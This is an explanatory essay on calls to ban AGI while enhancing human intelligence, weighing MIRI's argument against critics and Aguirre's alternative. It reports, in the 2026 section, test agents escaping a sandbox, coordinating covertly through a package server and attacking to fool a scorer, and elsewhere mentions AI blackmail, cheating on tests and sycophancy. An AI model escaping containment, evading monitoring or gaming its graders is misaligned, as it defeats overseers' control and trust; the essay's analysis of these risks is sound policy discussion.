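# Calls to ban artificial general intelligence and improve humans instead

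## What is proposed, and who proposes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as capable humans. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and campaigners expect such a system, or the more powerful ones that would follow it, to escape human control, and they want governments to ban its development. A few of them also want humanity to make itself more intelligent instead, slowly and within limits. Someone can support a ban on AGI but find the idea of altering humans repellent, or welcome enhanced humans and also want companies to build AGI.

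The best-known version of this proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes first shutting down frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), then gradually increasing the intelligence of some human researchers to one or two steps above Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people could work out over years or decades how to build superhuman AI safely. They call this the most promising of several paths that don't rely on AI, but say it is very uncertain that the plan would work.

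Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI development first, then enhance humans while the halt protects them. A more familiar idea is that people should upgrade themselves, for instance with brain implants, to keep up with the machines while companies go on building them. Yudkowsky and Soares flatly reject this in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, where they compare enhanced humans racing a superintelligence to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, racing a Model T.

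### The vocabulary

Two people who both support "a ban on AGI" may have quite different laws in mind, partly because people define AGI in different ways. Under the definition above, a single program would count as AGI if it could replace competent workers in most office and laboratory jobs, from accountants to structural engineers. Stop AI, an American civil-resistance group, sets the bar higher in one respect. Its proposal, last revised in February 2025, defines AGI as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. Yet the group also asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that falls far short of that bar.

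*Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental work. An example would be a system that could answer in a week a question that would take the world's physicists a century. Many proposals target superintelligence but not AGI. Stop AI targets AGI as well because it expects AGI to become superintelligence quickly once AI can do AI research better than human researchers.

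*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example of failure from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the program to race but rewarded something slightly different, and it learned to collect the same targets over and over without ever finishing the course.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to some AI development, for a set time or until rules exist, as when OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs in the summer of 2026. A *moratorium* is a pause that governments impose. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while people would keep access to current, safe applications. A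 *ban* is a legal prohibition with no end date. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, but a ban can also have an *exit condition*, which must be met before governments lift it.

Campaigners do not use "pause" and "ban" consistently. PauseAI (2024), an international campaign group, wants developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 until people know how to make such systems safe and can keep them under democratic control. This pause has no end date, and if the conditions were never met, it would last as long as any ban. MIRI's draft also has no end date and would hold until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk.

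*Human enhancement* means raising human abilities beyond their usual range by biological or technical means. Some paralysed people already have brain implants that let them type and move a mouse, but these count as treatment because they restore an ability. An implant that let a healthy person absorb a textbook faster than by reading it would be enhancement, but nobody has one. Advocates call the enhancement of thinking *human intelligence amplification* (HIA). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on the subject who blogs as tsvibt, uses the phrase throughout his work. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he concludes that smarter humans would probably lower the risk that AGI wipes humanity out.

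### Who holds which half

There are four positions on whether to stop AGI and whether to enhance humans. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want to do both. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement from a broad coalition, opposes a race to superintelligence and also opposes an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who has led the transhumanist association Humanity+, thinks the danger from AGI is small and the benefits are large. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. President Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight of AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but that dispute does not involve enhancement.

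| | Enhance humans | Do not enhance humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban AGI** | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| **Do not ban AGI** | Ben Goertzel | Donald Trump |

Two of these placements are rough. Trump is in his corner by default, as any politician would be who neither bans AGI nor has a plan to make citizens smarter. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* targets superintelligence, not AGI as such. According to the copy on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the Declaration's signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so an individual signatory might well accept some forms of enhancement.

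Only a few writers and researchers publicly argue for both banning AGI and enhancing humans, and they rely on one another's views. The first reason Benson-Tilsen gives for thinking that smarter humans would help is that Yudkowsky thinks so. He adds that almost everyone else whose judgement he somewhat trusts on such risks seems to favour the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "many people" who find it promising and would start by shutting down the AI companies. Neither text gives names or a count. More people seem to sympathise with the combination than argue for it, at least among those who already worry about AGI, but it has no mass movement behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who dislike enhancement can still join them on the shutdown and argue about the rest once the immediate danger has passed.

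The campaign groups say little about enhancement. Stop AI's proposal covers limits on computing power, deepfakes, insurance claims and votes by professions on whether to allow AI tools, but it does not mention enhancement. It does state a belief that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", which is compatible with either leaving humans as they are or improving them. None of the seventeen questions in PauseAI's *FAQ* concerns enhancement. In the last of its *Core Positions*, PauseAI calls for citizens, policymakers and international bodies to make an informed decision about the future of AI, but does not mention human biology.

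The Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* lists ControlAI, a third campaign group, with Yudkowsky and PauseAI as part of a concerned minority in a debate that mostly takes the arrival of AGI for granted. This indicates ControlAI's position on AGI, but not its view of enhancement, if it has one.

These groups don't belong in the top right corner of the table, because their silence is not opposition. They may be silent because a campaign against AGI can hope to recruit both religious conservatives and transhumanists, and would probably lose one or the other if it took a side on changing human nature. This is a guess about motives, but the offer from Yudkowsky and Soares to postpone the argument is some evidence for it.

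### What "improving humans" can mean

In this debate, "improving humans" covers three projects, and a person can support any one of them while opposing the others. Almost nobody objects to the idea when it is stated vaguely.

The first is to alter bodies and brains through genetic changes, implants or other medical means. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this when they write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and it is the only one of the three properly called *enhancement*. The changes stay with the person, and some genetic changes would pass to the person's children. Most of the moral objections apply to this approach.

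Some proposals would give people better tools rather than improve people themselves. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, that humanity should not build uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence but should build many other forms of AI, provided they remain human tools. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* makes a related economic argument that ordinary people may lose the bargaining power their labour gave them as AI takes over work, so engineers should spread decentralised technology that keeps people economically relevant. Such tools don't improve their users' own abilities. A good diagnostic program helps a doctor treat patients better, for example, but she is no more capable without it than she was before. This will not satisfy someone who thinks today's humans are not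 clever enough to solve alignment, unless the tools are clever enough to make up the difference, and tools that clever may be what a ban is meant to prevent.

Brain implants are hard to classify as either tools or improvements to people. An implant is a tool that a surgeon puts inside the skull. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already move information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual cortex is very good at taking in words. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect in the right way with a person's existing beliefs and skills, not just deliver data, and scientists are still far from knowing how the brain stores either beliefs or skills. An implant that did this would also change the person.

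The remaining project is to improve schools, science and governments' responsiveness to the people they serve. Aguirre wants new governance structures alongside the new tools. *The Intelligence Curse* calls on policymakers to bring institutions closer to the public, but warns that institutional reform alone would not stay stable if people had lost their economic importance. None of this requires altering anyone's genome, and it is the kind of improvement that opponents of enhancement can most easily support.

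Benson-Tilsen responds to the objection that humanity lacks wisdom and good values, and that more IQ will not supply them. He argues that judgement, wisdom and steering a whole society towards better values are all difficult cognitive tasks, so more brainpower would help with them. He also expects society to have some influence on very bright children, since a richer and less strained one could give them better schooling and fewer reasons to turn against it. His reply is only partly convincing. Peer review and courts of appeal catch errors without making any individual reviewer or judge cleverer, which suggests that institutions can provide some of the improvement he expects from greater intelligence. These examples do not show how much institutions could help with a problem as hard as alignment.

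### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved despite earlier attempts. They had no permission to communicate with one another or use the internet, but they turned an internal server for software packages into a message board and reached the internet through it. They carried out the main attack between July 11 and 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports the findings of two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research: about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked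 so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were concerned about. OpenAI did not discover what its agents had done until July 20, a week after the attack peaked. The company called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last one. By early September legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the American bill, cited this breach and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, so the episode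 is better evidence of how badly a leading company monitored its agents than of what AGI would do. It also bears almost entirely on the ban, since it does nothing to make human enhancement more feasible. If the danger is as close as the campaigners now believe, enhancement would arrive too late to help without a halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued.

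## The case for banning AGI until humans are smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares reach both halves of their proposal by a single argument. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will probably kill everyone.
2. Its builders have to get alignment right on the first real try, because a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to make a second one.
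3. Today's researchers and institutions can't tell sound alignment work from unsound.
4. Decades more of the same kind of effort wouldn't change that.
5. So governments should stop AGI, and humanity should first produce people who are able to solve the problem.

The first four premises would equally support a permanent ban. To support a temporary one, one must also believe that somewhat smarter people could solve alignment, and that superintelligence would be worth having once they did. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe alignment as far beyond today's researchers but not fundamentally unsolvable. MIRI (2024), a strategy update by chief executive Malo Bourgon, adds that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

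### How MIRI came to this view

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's update, he studied the problem properly, concluded that he had been completely wrong, and moved the organisation to alignment around 2003. A plan to make people smarter would repeat that mistake if it relied on intelligence to make them good. Yudkowsky and Soares instead trust enhanced researchers because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and so would start with ordinary human motives.

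Long before MIRI's leaders took up the idea, other people proposed enhancing humans first. In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people at von Neumann's level, which he put at an IQ of 180 or more. He suggested investing in those techniques and trying to delay AI until the children had grown up and could do the research. Dai returned to the proposal in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, and credited the underlying idea to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He also recalled that Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for "IA first" (intelligence amplification first), and that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed.

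Yudkowsky had by then tentatively rejected the idea. In a paper that another participant quoted in the same discussion, he wrote that he was not confident that "Friendly AI", his name at the time for aligned AI, was easier or safer than augmenting humans. He said he might switch jobs if someone found an augmentation technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. Dai suspects that "IA first" never caught on because Yudkowsky was optimistic about building Friendly AI directly, but admits he has no direct evidence.

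That optimism did not last. MIRI started a new research programme in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. By late 2021 Yudkowsky saw no way to avoid disaster through hard work alone. He also saw little value in slowing AI down. When an invited researcher asked him that September about stirring up public fear of AI, he asked what purpose a delay of three months or two years would serve if everyone died at the end of it.

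Then the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and during that year MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. The main text of the 2024 update asks for an international halt. Enhancement comes up only in the footnotes, where Bourgon reports that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think it should instead pursue enhancement, for example through uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Bourgon notes that MIRI's staff differ in how hopeful they are about alignment research. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in another footnote. She thought research was where MIRI had most to offer in the medium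 and long term, and wanted it to keep a substantial focus there.

Yudkowsky himself put premises 3 and 4 most bluntly, in a Twitter exchange that Dai reposted under the update. He wrote that he no longer believed this civilisation would get to alignment with "30-50 years of hard work", and that intelligence augmentation would have to come first. His reason was that the present academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment work from bogus work.

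In 2025 Yudkowsky made the case at length to the interviewer Daniel Faggella in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of The Trajectory's series on governing AGI. He focused on the limits of human thinking and on humanity's poor record of getting new projects right the first time. By the time the book's supplement appeared, he and Soares no longer emphasized uploading and were asking biotechnologists to get in touch.

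### Whether superintelligence would kill everyone

According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. The first part is hardly disputed. Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence.

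The second part depends on how companies make these systems. Developers train a very large network until its behaviour scores well, without specifying or seeing the motives that produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be a system whose drives mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. The mismatch does limited harm while the system is weak, but a superintelligence would be able to reshape the world to suit its own drives, and people would be unable to stop it.

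Supporters of a ban cite as evidence an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made it extremely sycophantic. These cases show that training leaves models with behaviour nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence about what goals more capable systems will have, because we would also expect such cases if developers were gradually getting better at a messy job.

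MIRI's writers often compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who had many children but still produced people who use contraception. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders select for the trait they want and keep checking what they get. He expects that people who bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably succeed across the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest friendly people carefully ran the process, he thinks it might break down only at a level very far beyond present human abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in the supplement that an enormous gulf in thinking and motivation separates humans from even those AIs trained to sound human, whereas breeders work with brains much like their own. The disagreement is about how alien a trained system is, which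 nobody can yet measure reliably.

Early writers on alignment expected that explaining human values to a machine would be very hard. But as *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out, today's language models seem to understand human values rather well, at least in language, and much better than they understand physics. People on MIRI's side reply that they always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about those values. They are right that understanding and caring are different, but a developer who can explain human values to a machine is still better off than one who can't, and this probably has some bearing on how hard the rest of the job is.

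The claim is also conditional, though this isn't clear from the book's title. According to a *Book Review* on LessWrong, the claim is that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence using anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer would add "probably" but otherwise agrees. MIRI's leaders are more confident. A commenter in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, observed that their estimate of over 90% is far higher than that of almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk, including Christiano and Rohin Shah, who have certainly engaged with the arguments.

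A government that believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would have ample reason to stop the companies, so the case for a ban does not depend on the chance being 90%. The exact difficulty of alignment matters much more to what happens after a ban. According to Herd, if alignment is very hard, humanity has to shut AI down or likely die, and if it is less hard, people should mainly work on alignment. Someone who thinks it is less hard might still welcome a pause, but would want ordinary researchers to spend it working on alignment.

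### One real try

Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses space probes to explain the second premise. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere, and if they missed something, it may crash, as the Mars Polar Lander seems to have done at a cost of more than a hundred million dollars. The book argues that superintelligence would be harder to get right than even the hardest of these missions, because AI companies have no theory of the minds they train as precise as the one rocket scientists use to reach even an unfamiliar destination. It also argues that AI companies could not recover from a failure as NASA could after the Polar Lander, when it was able to investigate the loss and send another craft.

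A developer can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take over. The decisive test comes with the first system strong enough to take over, and nobody can have seen beforehand how it behaves with that power. If a weaker model behaved well because it had no better option, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

Christiano objects that this framing downplays the non-critical tries. Developers will build many systems that could do serious damage but couldn't kill everyone, and they can learn from each failure. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, because people survived it and outside investigators could reconstruct what the agents had been after. But OpenAI took a week to notice that its own agents were responsible. Developers can learn by trial and error only if someone notices the error in time and the next system fails in a similar way to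 the last. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that nothing before the critical moment counts as practice. It is much more plausible if it means that practice won't teach developers everything they need to know, and that they will have to work out the rest by reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to have this ability to cross the gap. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine people who notice when they are rationalising, and who eventually stop expecting any clever idea to work unless it really does. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident. Their model is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could see satellite clocks drift. They warn against the example of the alchemists, whose feeling that they were on the way to turning lead into gold was no guide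 to whether they were.

Known geniuses are poor evidence that being very clever and being well calibrated go together. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy. Einstein published the wrong field equations for gravity in 1913 and defended them for about two years before he found the right ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they are asking for people one or two steps beyond Einstein. Perhaps people at that level would be well calibrated, but nobody has met one.

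### Telling good work from bad

Researchers who doubt they can solve alignment often hope AI will do it for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think premise 3 rules this out. An AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Nobody has a set of known correct answers to train it on, and nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to fool an automated scorer, and a system asked for alignment proposals might go to similar lengths to satisfy whoever grades them.

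Premise 3 is false as a blanket statement about alignment research, because researchers can test some alignment tools directly. For instance, they can plant a fault in a model and see whether the tool finds it. Checking is also often easier than discovering, and a mathematician can verify a proof that she would never have found, although alignment has no equivalent of the agreed rules for judging a proof. Premise 3 is more convincing about the cases that worry MIRI most, where the system under test is smarter than the testers and may know that they are testing it.

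Premise 4 is the boldest. In the discussion under MIRI's update, one reader argued that people of ordinary ability might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The reader estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people have ever tried an original approach, and that many of them share the same background assumptions. A field can look hopeless until somebody replaces its mistaken concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and then special relativity arrived almost at once. Yudkowsky and Soares see Einstein as evidence of how rare the necessary talent is, but this reader sees him as evidence that an unenhanced human can have it.

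Soares seems to hold a milder view of the problem than Yudkowsky. In the same discussion, a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf quoted an earlier essay in which Soares calls it "flatly false" that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He sees it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He is less hopeful because nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and he doesn't expect most people to see the need until it is too late. Taken alone, this view would call for a halt and for better-directed research during it. Soares may have grown more pessimistic between the essay and the 2024 footnote. Or he may think that people at the present level of ability will keep avoiding the hard parts however long they have, which is the only one of the two explanations that makes enhancement necessary.

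Easier remedies could also be tried first. Another reader of the update noted that nobody has attempted a long, intensive training programme for alignment researchers, although students routinely spend five or six years getting to a master's degree. If overconfidence is the main trouble, one could instead build an organisation whose central rule is to be extremely certain before acting. The supplement's own example also supports trying ordinary methods, since chemistry replaced alchemy, and physicists eventually learned to turn one element into another, without anyone's brain having changed. Yudkowsky and Soares fairly reply that one alchemist's error could not wipe out humanity, so the field could make errors for centuries and still recover. But their reply shows how much premise 4 depends on premise 2. If researchers get a good deal of informative practice before the critical try, decades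 of ordinary effort might well be enough.

### Why the ban and the enhancement need each other

Without a ban, enhancement would come too late. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, with one outlier at 52. Enhancing researchers would take time, and they would then need years or decades to do their work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Medical advances from weaker AI might speed up enhancement, but the two doubt that even enhanced researchers could design a safe superintelligence while racing competitors.

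A ban that held would also keep the new geniuses from advancing unsafe AI. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took the other side in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, though he said about a quarter of his comment was devil's advocacy. He observed that existing geniuses mostly don't work on making AI safe, and he thinks that, if anything, they have done more to advance the unsafe kind. In his view, more geniuses would speed up both sorts of research, and humanity would probably reach the same disaster sooner. A ban would not address his further concern that raw intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seem more or less independent, which bears on whether smarter people would make AI safer at all.

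Less obviously, the ban also depends on enhancement, which would supply the condition for ending it. Anyone who wants a ban to end some day needs a way of knowing when, and MIRI concedes in a footnote to the update that regulators may struggle to recognise when it is safe to go ahead. If premise 3 is right, they would struggle badly. Soares suggests that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue whole-brain emulation (uploading) or cognitive enhancement instead. He thinks this would be far less risky, and that officials could much more easily see whether it had worked. A ministry can find out whether a group of people solve problems that nobody else can, but not whether a theory of alignment is true.

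However, it supplies only part of one. Suppose that governments keep the ban for forty years and the enhanced researchers then announce that they know how to build a safe superintelligence. The officials deciding whether to lift the ban have ordinary intelligence, so by premise 3 they can't tell whether the researchers are right. They can verify that the researchers are brilliant, and perhaps that they have been reliable on other hard problems, but beyond that they have to trust them. That may be reasonable, just as it is reasonable for a patient to trust a surgeon, but a patient can look up how the surgeon's earlier operations went, and nobody will have built a superintelligence before.

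Enhancement also answers Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a delay would be for. That matters because he apparently doesn't expect a ban to last forever. As Byrnes understands his present view, a ban can at best delay AGI for some time, perhaps up to an extra decade or two, after which humanity needs another plan. A child whose parents chose her embryo in the year the ban began would, at best, be finishing her education when it ended. Enhancement can therefore be that plan only if the ban lasts longer than Yudkowsky seems to expect or somebody finds a way to enhance adults. Yudkowsky and Soares do hedge against this problem by urging humanity to look into other routes as well.

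### If alignment comes to look easy

Premises 3 and 4 are both claims that alignment is very hard for people like us, and Dai thinks it risky for MIRI to rely so heavily on this. In the Twitter exchange that he reposted, he asked Yudkowsky why he relied entirely on that argument, since if Yudkowsky was right about the state of civilisation, policymakers couldn't tell that he was right. Under the update, Dai added a more practical worry. If alignment appears to make progress over the next few years, MIRI and those close to it would lose so much credibility that they could not switch to any other argument about AI risk. This would happen whether the progress was real or was fake progress that most people couldn't distinguish from the real thing.

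Dai accepts much of MIRI's conclusion. He puts the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50% as well. He counts both extinction and the loss of most of the future's potential value as doom. These estimates leave roughly a 25% chance of a good outcome, and he considers the risk more than enough to justify something like a pause. But the second risk does not depend on how hard alignment is. He would rather tell people that philosophy is hard and that humans have safety problems of their own, such as being easily persuaded of strange beliefs.

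The commenter orthonormal replied that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that if alignment turned out to be easier, people should trust MIRI less on other topics. The commenter who wrote on MIRI's behalf agreed, but denied that MIRI's case depended on a single claim. On this view, policymakers don't need to judge whether alignment is generations away, because they can see that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leaders of the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time. The same commenter said that without the premise that alignment won't arrive in time, they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention.

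That last admission is honest, and it largely grants Dai's point. It also fits how MIRI has chosen to speak in public. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, contrasts MIRI with incrementalists who think moderation preserves their access to government and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. Both camps say what they sincerely believe, and both think this is also the better publicity strategy.

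MIRI has so far avoided the embarrassment that Dai foresaw. A series of break-ins by AI agents moved legislators in 2026, because it made the companies look less in control of their systems. A politician can want to ban superintelligence because of those incidents without having any opinion on how long alignment would take. Support of that kind would probably survive good news from alignment researchers better than support based on premises 3 and 4. But it would give nobody a reason to spend decades raising cleverer researchers, because the case for enhancement, unlike the case for a ban, depends on alignment being too hard for the people we already have.

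## The case for banning AGI and leaving human nature alone

Many people who want AGI or superintelligence stopped see no need for smarter humans. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans because they think alignment is too hard for today's researchers, but Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute expects terrible trouble even if today's researchers solve it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) warns that a handful of companies could still absorb much of the world's economic and social activity, many more people could still build weapons of mass destruction, and a major power would still act if a rival were gaining a decisive advantage.

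Part of the difficulty is deciding whom an aligned AI should serve. Aguirre distinguishes an obedient system, which is loyal to its user, from a sovereign one, which acts for the general good by its own judgment. An obedient AGI could make its owner enormously powerful, while a sovereign one would hold the power itself, and people could only hope that it kept treating them well. Aguirre also doubts that anyone knows how to build either kind, but his worry about power would remain even if someone learned how.

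He therefore wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and wants engineers to build powerful tools instead. People would use these tools to cure diseases and do better science, but would otherwise stay much as they are.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

"Human-level AI" is a poor phrase to put in a law because people's abilities vary enormously, and a machine may be far better than anyone at arithmetic but worse than most people at planning. Aguirre replaces the phrase with three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much direction from a user. Generality is breadth, including the ability to take up new kinds of task. Intelligence is competence at mental work. He thinks the great danger is a single system with a high degree of all three.

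Some existing programs have intelligence, generality or autonomy, but not all three. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does nothing else. A chatbot that answers questions about law, cookery and calculus is general and fairly intelligent, but its user decides what to do with the answers. A driverless taxi acts on its own all day but can only drive.

Suppose a drug company uses software of the first two kinds. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, the chatbot summarises the literature, and a chemist picks the next experiment. If the company then buys a system that picks the experiments, orders the materials and interprets the results, it no longer needs the chemist, and perhaps nobody there can explain what the lab is doing. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine the three properties, and that a machine that also combined them could replace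 people entirely.

He reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that could perform essentially all human mental tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single human can do this, though a large group of top experts working together might. He also recognises two weaker grades of general-purpose system, one that competes with ordinary people and one that competes with experts. His category of "Tool AI" may include the weaker of these two, as long as its makers can guarantee control over it. He would therefore let people keep much of the AI they already had when he wrote.

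### Aguirre's four measures

Aguirre begins with the computation that AI needs, because governments can measure it. Training a model like those in the GPT series took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do as many. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, and only a handful make the specialised chips. Aguirre wants governments to require standard reports of the computation used to train and run AI, and to develop technical ways to verify them.

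Aguirre would then set hard caps on the computation used to train AI models and to run them. A cap on training alone would leave a large gap, because a trained model can often give better answers if it works for longer. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, spent 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. A competent person solves such a puzzle in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to keep pace. Producing text at human speed takes only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A cap on running models would limit this extra computation and how far a system could outpace the people supervising it. He wants the caps written into law and built into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features.

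His third measure is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if it took every reasonable care. This would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours, which protect them from such claims. A firm that sells a program for reading X-rays could keep this protection by leaving the program narrow, so it would have a legal reason not to turn the program into an independent agent. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. It does little to deter a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay, and it does nothing to deter one that would leave no survivors to sue.

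The last measure is a system of tiers. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability both before building them and before releasing them. Weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter oversight. Aguirre thinks countries could start on liability and oversight immediately and work towards international agreements later.

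The website Keep the Future Human calls all four measures politically feasible and possible with present technology. The claim about technology is easier to believe than the one about politics. In the essay itself, Aguirre admits that the political and social will is missing. He expects that, if it comes in time, it will come from the public realising what the companies are doing.

To show that humanity can turn a technology down, Aguirre cites the limits it has already set on nuclear technology, space weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. The last example is encouraging up to a point. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But that limit is much easier to keep than a ban on AGI would be, because nobody stood to make a fortune from editing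 embryos. By Aguirre's own account, the builders of AGI could gain a significant fraction of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and governments could gain a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

The same example is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would loosen the old limit on altering people to help people cope with the new limit on AI. Aguirre cites the old limit as a precedent for restraint, but that is not an argument that altering people is always wrong. He also allows that humanity as a whole might one day choose to build more sovereign AI systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that modestly increasing human intelligence would help develop that science.

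### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 a coalition met in New Orleans for three days and drew up *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March. The institute put its name to the preamble. The signatories endorsed the spirit of the thirty-three principles that follow, which are grouped under headings such as "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Protecting the Human Experience".

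Only the preamble condemns people who would alter humanity. None of the principles mentions genes, embryos, implants or any other change to the body. The few that come closest, such as bans on AI companies stunting children's physical or mental growth or exploiting data about users' emotional states, protect people from those companies. A geneticist who wanted to raise the next generation's intelligence could readily sign them. The coalition as a whole has therefore agreed on much less than the preamble suggests.

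The agreed position is that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The wording closely follows an earlier public appeal, the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The prohibition would stay in place as long as experts disagreed or the public withheld its support.

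If Yudkowsky is right that today's institutions can't tell sound alignment work from unsound, scientists might one day reach a consensus on a method that doesn't work, and public support wouldn't correct the error. Still, a broad consensus is a far stricter test than the confidence of the company that wants to build the system. The coalition can also wait longer than MIRI, because someone who expects controllable tools to bring health and prosperity could accept the prohibition indefinitely.

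Below the level of superintelligence, the principles mostly regulate how developers build AI. They require every powerful system to have an off-switch, and they prohibit designing any system to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, outside reviewers must examine it before anyone develops it. A company that met these conditions could presumably build an AI as capable as a good engineer, so the *Declaration* is more permissive about AGI than Aguirre is.

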